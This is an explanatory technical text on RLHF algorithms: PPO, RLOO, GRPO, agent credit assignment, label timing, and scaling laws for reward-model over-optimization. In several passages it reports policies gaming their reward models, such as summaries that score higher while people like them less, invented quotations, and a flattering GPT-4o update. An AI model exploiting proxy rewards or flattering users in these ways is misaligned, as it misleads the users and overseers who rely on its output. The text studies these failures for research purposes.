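4. The policy makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. *Clipping* removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round.
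5. The value network trains to predict the rewards more accurately. The program goes through the same summaries four times before the policy writes new ones.

Write $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for that token's reward. With no discounting, the advantage is

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

Suppose a three-token text earns a final score of 0.4, with no KL penalty, and the value network's predictions before the three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. At $\lambda=0$, each token is credited with the change in the prediction, which gives advantages of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3. The second token's −0.4 comes from the drop from 0.5 to 0.1, so if the network was wrong about that drop, the policy is trained on a wrong advantage. At $\lambda=1$, each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction made before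 it, which gives 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. This avoids relying on later predictions, but each advantage then also depends on the random sampling of later tokens. The TL;DR reproduction set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

A value network makes sense for a robot. The policy starts with random movements, so what follows any one movement varies enormously. The network averages out some of that variation, which is worth a few errors in its estimates. Rewards at every step also give the network plenty to learn from.

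### Simpler methods for a bandit

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2024) argued that RLHF needs few of PPO's components. They reasoned that a language model starts out fluent, so only a few tokens are likely at any point, and a single update is unlikely to do much damage. They tested this by removing parts of PPO. The policy earned more reward as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, which suggests that the value network's errors outweighed the benefit of its steadier estimates. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it helped slightly if at all.

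They then tried REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole answer as one action. It uses the basic reward-weighted update but first subtracts a *baseline* from the reward. Without a baseline, the update would strongly raise the probability of both an answer that scores 8 and one that scores 9. With a baseline of 8.5, it lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second. If the baseline doesn't depend on the answer, subtracting it makes single updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

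The simplest version used a running average of all rewards as the baseline. A better version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the first three average 2, so the best one gets $6-2=4$. Because the other answers provide the baseline, RLOO needs no value network.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR data and on Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with human-written summaries or, for dialogue, with the replies that labellers had preferred. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer.

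| Method | Unit treated as an action | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | Whole answer | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

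The two middle rows are the best test of the bandit view. Treating tokens as separate actions, with a learned baseline, did no better than treating the whole answer as one action, with a running average as the baseline. The PPO row is less convincing. Its answers on the Llama dialogue task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 to 61 for the other methods in the table, so that run may have been badly tuned. RLOO also uses more answers per prompt than the other methods, which takes more computing time. The reward model scored only complete answers, and Ahmadian and colleagues left open what happens when rewards arrive partway through an answer.

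### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came out of similar doubts about the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, points out that the value network is usually about as large as the policy, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead draws a group of answers to the same question and gives answer $i$ the advantage

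$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer gets this number. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is almost the same as RLOO, which leaves each answer out of its own average. Leaving it out only multiplies the difference between the answer's score and the average by $G/(G-1)$, which is 1.016 for a group of 64. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

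The DeepSeekMath team generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question and scored them with a reward model. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train a much larger general model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

Group comparison suits reward models trained on comparison labels. People compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels don't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. Subtracting the group's average removes that unknown difference between prompts, while subtracting a running average over all prompts leaves it in.

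Dividing by the standard deviation has stranger effects. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 7.9. If all 64 are correct or all are wrong, the group provides no information. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *OR Else* (2026) cites later work that found a bias towards longer answers in GRPO and corrected it.

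Robots may not always need a value network either. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the group baseline beyond language models and reports results that match or beat PPO's on a set of standard benchmarks. Researchers therefore probably kept the value network in early RLHF as much out of habit as because the task needed it.

### When an early answer changes later ones

Each reply in a conversation affects what the user writes next, so a conversation is not a bandit problem, in which choices don't affect later situations. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers still chose between two replies at each turn, before seeing how the conversation would continue after either one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) tests whether comparing whole conversations is better.

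The researchers had Gemini write conversations between a teacher and a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. A teacher who asks about this may get through less material in that turn but teach better afterwards. The researchers trained two small language models on these conversations, one to play each role, and then improved the teacher with reinforcement learning, using preferences from another language model.

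In the turn-by-turn version of the training, the judge saw two replies at each turn and chose which would be better for the conversation as a whole. A variant continued the conversation from each reply, and the judge compared the endings. In the whole-conversation version, the judge compared two complete conversations on the same topic and gave no feedback before the end. This version also trained a value network, but the network made one prediction per turn instead of one per token.

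Comparing whole conversations worked better. A judge preferred the teacher trained this way with ordinary RLHF to the turn-by-turn one in 60% of comparisons, and to the more generous version in 59%. When the judge was Gemini Ultra, which had supplied the training preferences, it preferred the whole-conversation teacher to the turn-by-turn one in 55% of comparisons for teachers with 770 million parameters and 82% for teachers with 3 billion. A method that learned directly from preferences, without reducing them to one score per conversation, did better still.

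Lang and colleagues suggest that the judge could not tell from one reply how the conversation would go, so its turn-by-turn labels were often wrong. The more generous version avoided that guess, but its labels went out of date as the teacher's later behaviour changed. More frequent feedback was therefore worse than a single judgment at the end.

In a second experiment, a model played a car dealer trying to get a high price, and its score was based on the sale price. Training on comparisons between whole conversations gave an average score of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for training on the price itself. Asking a high price can look like a mistake in a single turn but lead to a good result by the end of the conversation.

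The students, customers and judges in these experiments were all models, and the conversations were short. Real users can leave, change the subject or return a week later, and the same conversation is hard to repeat with the same person. The result is still evidence against scoring each turn of a chat separately, as the early preference experiments did with single happy sentences.

### One score for a long run

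An agent has the same problem over many more steps. In 2019 the policy got one score for every 24 tokens it wrote. An agent that writes 40,000 tokens and gets one score at the end has about 1,700 times fewer scores per token, and many runs are longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of *credit assignment* (working out which actions caused an outcome), cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If GRPO gives every token the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

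A single score can still be useful when the output is long. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME mathematics problems, nearly 1,000 times the length of a continuation written to sound happy. Its developers trained it with GRPO on whether the final answer was correct, and it learned to reason at length.

The effect of each decision on the outcome may matter more than the number of tokens. Suppose that half of an agent's runs succeed, and that some choice raises the chance of success to 60%. Comparing about 200 runs with the choice and 200 without it would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the choice adds only one percentage point, the comparison needs about 40,000 runs in total. A long run can contain many useful choices that each add very little.

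Tools also add a different kind of difficulty, because an agent sees only part of the state of the websites and databases it works with. When a model solves a mathematics problem on its own, the text so far describes the whole situation. Zhang proves that the record of an agent's run may not even show whether an action helped or did harm.

For example, suppose an agent happens to refresh the page in every run with a hidden fault and in no others, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the runs with the fault would have failed without the refresh, or perhaps the fault was harmless and refreshing would have ruined the other runs. The logs would be identical in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to restore the same situation and try the other action, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a live website.

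GRPO's baseline is also poorly suited to the later steps of a run. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GRPO compares a run's reward with the average reward of runs from the same starting point, even though the agent's chance of success changes along the way. An agent might begin with a 50% chance of success, cut it to 10% with a careless deletion, and raise it to 40% by finding a backup. If the run then fails, the deletion and the recovery get the same negative credit.

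### Giving credit to turns

Some researchers still defend using a single score. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, calls one score per run "simple and robust", but says it is slow to credit important early steps. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) notes that long-running agents still typically learn only from the final outcome.

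The main alternative is to treat each turn as an action. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) does this by placing a reward on the last token of each turn. The agent then receives rewards throughout the episode, much like the robots of 2017, although a turn is a far larger unit than one moment of movement.

*ProCredit* (2026) gives the clearest evidence about what makes this work. It ran a task's acceptance checks on the state of the environment during training, as well as at the end, and credited each turn with the progress made in it. Adding the same progress to the run's total score, without assigning it to turns, did not help. Dividing credit among tokens did not help either, and reducing the credit for early turns made results worse.

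ProCredit's checks measured what had already changed, while the judge of the teacher's replies had to guess what each reply would lead to. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with the finding that conversations are better judged whole. Turn-level credit may therefore depend on having something to measure. It is less useful when a good move, such as reading a file before editing it, makes no visible progress.

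When no intermediate check exists, some methods estimate credit from the policy or from other runs. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, the weights that show which earlier text it draws on, to trace which steps fed into the final response. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the method raised scores and used 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. As in ProCredit, the benefit depended on which steps got the rewards, not just on adding more of them.

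Such estimates can be wrong, because a good step may come before a run of bad luck. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a step's estimated credit less weight when most of the variation in outcomes seems to come from what happened afterwards. They report consistent gains on ScienceWorld and on simulated household and shopping tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole run, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own response was. Both methods keep the final score as part of the signal. The methods' developers ran the tests themselves, on simulated tasks much simpler than maintaining a large program.

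Hard tasks pose a further problem because a method that divides credit for success among steps needs some successes. *TRCA* (2026) argues that when almost every run fails, such methods provide little information about individual steps. It instead scores the change each action produces against a rubric and combines these scores with the final outcome.

The value network has also returned. *VETTA* (2026) trains one with separate predictions for turns and tokens, and saves compute by building it from only the early layers of the model the policy started from. Ahmadian and colleagues had good reason to drop the value network for short answers with one reward at the end. But an agent, like a robot, acts many times and changes the situation it faces next, so predicting how the rest of the run will go can again be worth the extra compute.

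## When the labels are collected

A reward model is first trained on people's comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. As training changes what the policy writes, the reward model has to score outputs unlike any that people have compared. For example, if the starting policy's summaries never contain invented quotations, no label shows that readers dislike them, and the policy may begin inventing quotations without losing any reward. The KL penalty is one guard against this. Another is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and update the reward model with them.

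There are three ways to time the labelling:

- **Offline:** people label the starting model's outputs, and nobody adds labels once training begins.
- **Batched:** people label a large set of outputs, the team trains a reward model and a policy, and people then label the new policy's outputs.
- **Online:** people label the current policy's outputs while it trains, and the team keeps updating the reward model.

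### Pong and happy sentences

Christiano and colleagues collected labels while the agent trained, and the number of questions people answered per step roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. The many early labels made the reward model fairly accurate from the start, and some later labels covered situations that the agent could reach only once it played better.

To see whether the later labels mattered, the team ran an ablation in which all the labels came from the beginning of training. A program generated 5,500 labels for each Atari game from the true reward. The reward model learned only part of that reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. An untrained player rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and few being won.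 The team concluded that human feedback generally needs to be given throughout training.

Ziegler and colleagues also built an online system for their language tasks. They trained the reward model once before the policy's training began and 19 more times during it. Like the 2017 team, they collected most labels early, and by halfway through training they had three-quarters of the labels they planned to add. They compared the online system with offline training on the same number of labels, all for texts from the original language model.

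The timing made little difference for the style tasks. Labellers preferred the online model's continuation to the offline model's for 50% of excerpts in the happy version and 52% in the descriptive version. For Reddit summaries, they preferred the online model's output 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which gives 65% for news summaries. The authors also found that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

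They suggested that style was different because it needs little data. A language model already represents the difference between happy and sad text, so a few thousand labels are enough to identify the quality people want. A summary can go wrong in many more ways, and a policy that has stopped making one kind of mistake may start making another.

Training with people was too expensive to repeat many times, so the summary result is less certain than 1,024 test articles per comparison might suggest. In the same table, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so chance differences between training runs can be large. Still, the online model won by a similar margin on both kinds of text.

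### Why the 2020 team used batches

Despite this result, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches in future work. Their online system had to collect labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy all at once, and a bug in any of these broke the whole run. To fix a problem, they often had to switch to offline training and then back again.

Label quality was also harder to control, because Scale AI had to check its workers quickly enough to keep up with training. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. Partly for this reason, the researchers failed to notice that labellers were rewarding summaries for copying.

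When labels are collected in batches, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and researchers have time to check the labels. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches in 2020, which they called "offline" collection. They retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. The summaries they sent to labellers came from many different policies, and they had no systematic plan for choosing them.

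According to the paper's breakdown of the final dataset, about 63% of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and summaries from models trained to imitate them. About 23% included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the rest included a summary that a reward model had picked as the best of several. So even in this repeated process, most labels compared summaries written by people or by models that had never been trained on a reward.

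Batches also let the 2020 team check whether labellers' standards were changing. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of the same imitation-trained model, and the rate at which labellers preferred the human-written ones stayed roughly constant. However, the team did not test batches against online collection. It also used larger models and trained its labellers more carefully, so its better results don't show that batches were better for the policy. The reasons for switching to batches were practical and apply to any team that pays people to label.

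### Weekly rounds and fixed datasets

InstructGPT was closer to offline training. Ouyang and colleagues write that the cycle of labelling and training can repeat indefinitely, but most of the answers their labellers compared came from models trained only to imitate labellers' answers, with some from PPO policies. Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their data.

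Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave the new policies to its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues call this "online" training, but they trained a new model each round, so it was batched in the sense used here. They wanted labels for better answers because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where there was little data. The team gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the answers varied.

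The team tested the value of these weekly rounds by training two models with the same settings and number of labels. One used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage of collection. The other used about 15,000 from that stage, 15,000 on answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that labelling better answers helps, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of picking good answers with a reward model.

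The labelled answers don't have to come from exactly the same policy that is being trained. Almost all of Anthropic's came from models with 52 billion parameters, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved when they trained on the resulting rewards. The smaller policies were harder to train stably, probably because their answers were unlike the labelled ones.

Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 successive rounds in 2023. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

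DPO made offline training much easier, since a developer can download a public set of comparisons and train on it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF systems still use preference data collected once from fixed policies.

In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 version of offline training, the policy still wrote new texts during training, and a reward model trained beforehand scored them. DPO on a fixed dataset instead uses only texts and labels collected before training starts.

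| Set-up | When people label | Texts the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Online, as in 2019 | Throughout training | New texts from the current policy |
| Batched | Between rounds of training | New texts from the current policy |
| Offline, as in 2019 | Before training | New texts from the current policy |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Before training | Only the labelled texts |

### New texts without new labels

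*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods in the last two rows of the table. Its "online" method uses new texts but no new human labels. An 11-billion-parameter model relabeled four public datasets, including the 2020 Reddit comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method first trained a preference model on the same labels, then used it to pick the better answer from each pair the policy wrote during training. Both methods used the same loss and policies with 770 million parameters.

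The online policies generally performed better at any given KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. This is surprising because both methods had the same information about what people prefer.

The researchers then tested possible explanations for the gap. They saved all the answers and choices from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, so a wider range of answers could not explain most of the gap. Offline training on answers from the best online policies didn't close it either. Using answers similar to those of the starting model did help, but that setup resembles the beginning of online training.

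Offline policies were also better at identifying the preferred answer in the fixed dataset, choosing it 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better answers, so learning to pick the preferred of two existing answers evidently does not teach a model to write a good one.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, supports this with more recent models. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on its own answers improved in 10 of 14 settings. When it trained on answers from a smaller model instead, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

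Even with new texts, a preference model trained only once, at the start, has the same weakness as the reward model in the Pong ablation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the labelled answers, and the policy eventually got worse.

### New labels in rounds or all the time

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether repeated rounds fix this weakness by running four, each with new labels for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimization, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality falls, decreased from round to round but never disappeared. Most methods improved little after the third round.

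Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, which supports what OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. Some of the benefit may have come from having more labels. Restarting each round from the imitation-trained model was also safer, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels instead of people.

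Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern version of the 2019 comparison. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices between answers to varied prompts. It compared offline collection, collection in batches of 25,600 labels, and online collection, which updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. In all three, the policy trained on its own new answers, so the timing of the labels was a main difference. Batched and online collection both did much better than offline.

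A fourth method did best. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win in each possible pair. The system then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would choose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". This is the 2017 idea of choosing pairs on which several reward models give different predictions, but it now takes much less compute because the small networks share one large language model and increase its size by less than 5%. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training on 200,000.

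Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the reward signal for every answer. They also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, as online versions of DPO do, but this worked only somewhat better than offline training with a reward model.

They project that with a million labels their method would match offline training on a billion, which is 5,000 times as many offline labels as they tested. Their labeller was a program, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that made choices exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and also judged the final results. It answered instantly and its standards never changed, so the experiment left out the difficulties with human labellers that had led OpenAI to collect labels in batches.

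The Pong result has proved a better guide to training assistants than the result for happy sentences. An assistant is more like the summarizer than the happy storyteller, because as its policy improves, it makes different mistakes, and the reward model needs labels for them. But the 2017 team's advice to interweave labelling with training seems stronger than necessary. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from an online run only slightly, performance stayed the same, so a policy can learn from somewhat old data. Lambert writes that developers now want labels for outputs from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version, and that the need for even this is "not well documented".

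### Feedback from users and agents

A deployed product can provide new labels continuously. Some products collect comparisons as well as thumbs up or down. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two answers and lets them pick the better one. Lambert notes that some companies train on such feedback while others use it only to compare models. Midjourney trains its image generator on users' choices among several pictures.

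Product feedback comes from the users who made the requests, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what users wanted. But a company can't train its users to judge answers or use a test to remove careless users, so the quality problems of 2019 return on a larger scale. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was excessively flattering, and named a reward based on users' thumbs up and down as one likely cause. Product feedback also arrives in batches unless the model changes continuously, since users are judging a finished version.

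For agents, new outputs can be expensive even without human labels, because each attempt may involve many searches and tool calls. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a web research agent trained with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. A model first trained by imitation made several attempts at each task. The researchers paired its two highest-scoring attempts with its two lowest-scoring ones, which gave up to four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in all. The training is offline but uses the agent's own attempts, which *CroCo* found worked better than another model's. If the agent later learned to use a new tool or search differently, it would still reach situations that none of those attempts covered.

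## Measuring success with simulated judges and reused tasks

Nobody can calculate how good a summary is, so it is hard to measure how well a policy has learned to write one. Early RLHF researchers often avoided this problem by replacing the labeller with a program. They picked a reward they could calculate, had the program choose the output with the higher reward, and hid the reward from the policy. They could then easily check the policy against the true reward as often as they liked. Much of what researchers know about RLHF comes from these simulated labellers and from a few small tasks that later studies reused.

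### Game scores in place of people

In 2017 the simulated labeller was the program used in the ablations. It judged clips by the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues averaged each simulated experiment over three to five runs but ran each experiment with people only once.

Human and simulated labels gave broadly similar results. On most robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. On most Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suspected that human labels did worse because people made mistakes, and because contractors used different standards and worked at uneven speeds. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones on Enduro and on Ant, a task with a simulated walking robot. For Ant, contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which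 turned out to be a useful hint.

The team had also adjusted the tasks so that the program and the people would judge much the same thing. The standard robot tasks deduct reward for large turning forces at the joints, which a person watching a video can't see, so the researchers removed that deduction. An assistant's answers have no true reward to adjust in this way.

### A review classifier in place of readers

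For the task of writing happy sentences, Ziegler and colleagues simulated a labeller with a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews. The classifier's score was the log odds that a text was positive, and the simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest score. A small GPT-2 model trained on a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

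Knowing the reward also let the team calculate the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$, following the formula for the best policy. They plotted the weighted average reward against the KL divergence for different values of $\beta$, with their trained policies on the same graph. The method works only at fairly low KL divergences, because at higher ones the best policy relies on texts too rare to turn up in a sample.

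Reward-versus-KL plots became a common way to compare training methods. They show how much reward each method gets at the same distance from the reference model. Comparing final scores alone would favour whichever method moved furthest, because a method can always get more reward by moving further.

The classifier was less useful as a guide to what readers want. People preferred a model trained on 5,000 human labels to one trained on the classifier for 77% of excerpts. A happy passage in a novel evidently differs from a favourable product review. The experiment was a good test of whether the training method could raise a known reward, but a model that did well on it could still write sentences that were happy in a way readers didn't want.

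### Summaries that got worse with training

Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test with human judges. They trained several policies on one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

Light training improved the summaries. Heavier training produced summaries that labellers liked less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the policies had moved 250 nats from its starting point. This experiment used an early version of the reward model, and a better one might have stayed accurate for longer.

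The team's later reward models did well on fixed tests. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger of the two main models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. It also scored original summaries above versions with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time. But these tests used existing summaries, whereas training a policy amounts to a search for summaries that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates.

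Even so, the reward model was a better target than ROUGE, the automatic score it replaced. The team compared them using *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grew, summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen using the reward models.

### Two curves for over-optimization

Every point on the 2020 graph needed new human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model as a simulated labeller. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies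 against the proxies. They then treated the gold model's score as the true measure of quality.

They used both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ doesn't train a policy, but choosing the best of $n$ answers changes which answers come out, by a KL divergence of

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ this is 5.9 nats. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from a starting value of 0, closely followed these curves:

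$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$ for best-of-$n$ and $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ for reinforcement learning, which gives the following results.

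| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which all improvement is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^2\approx7.4$, or 55 nats, and by 403 nats the policy is no better than at the start. If $\beta$ were 0.15 instead, the peak would be at 403 nats. Small errors in the fitted numbers can therefore move the predicted peak a long way, which makes the formula risky to use for deciding when to stop training.

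The team chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is harder to interpret near the start, where its slope is infinite, and the authors say it probably doesn't hold there.

Gao and colleagues suggest different causes for the two fitted numbers. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such error slows improvement and affects $\alpha$, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to answers unlike the labelled ones. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

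Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train on them for longer before quality fell. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance.

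The KL penalty had less effect than its place in the method suggests. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping training early. This result may depend heavily on training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's movement away from its starting point.

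They also used the curve to estimate how much collecting fresh labels in rounds would help. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the fitted numbers stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first few rounds add the most. This is consistent with a later experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, in which most methods improved little after the third round.

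The gold model stands in for human judges, which limits what the curves can show. It may share mistakes with the proxies, since all of them were GPT-3 models. If they all overrate confident answers, the gold score will keep rising while people become less satisfied. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

### How many labels a policy can use

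*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimization in DPO and similar methods too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The paper measures quality by GPT-4's preferences, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. They treat the problem as choosing the best of many answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons, its average improvement can be at most

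$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on labels exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Even perfect labels can only identify the best of these, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once $M$ is large, ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget only about 2.3 nats larger.

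To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

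These experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the 2.3-nat figure is probably too strict for PPO. The theory also assumes that answers are unrelated, whereas a real reward model learns about new answers from similar ones. The theory is more useful as evidence that more labels bring diminishing returns than as a rule for setting the budget.

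### Old tasks for new methods

Researchers kept using the early tasks long after the original studies. OpenAI had released its Reddit comparisons, so anyone could run an RLHF experiment without hiring labellers. Studies in 2024 used these data to reproduce PPO, argue for REINFORCE, and compare online with offline training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO with three tests closely related to the earlier work. In the first, a GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and the same sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

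For the TL;DR task, they started from a public model that already imitated human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The third test used single exchanges from Anthropic's dialogue data. The only PPO model they tried on this test, a public one, did no better than an untuned model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. The test closest to a general assistant therefore didn't compare DPO with a working version of PPO, the method it was meant to replace.

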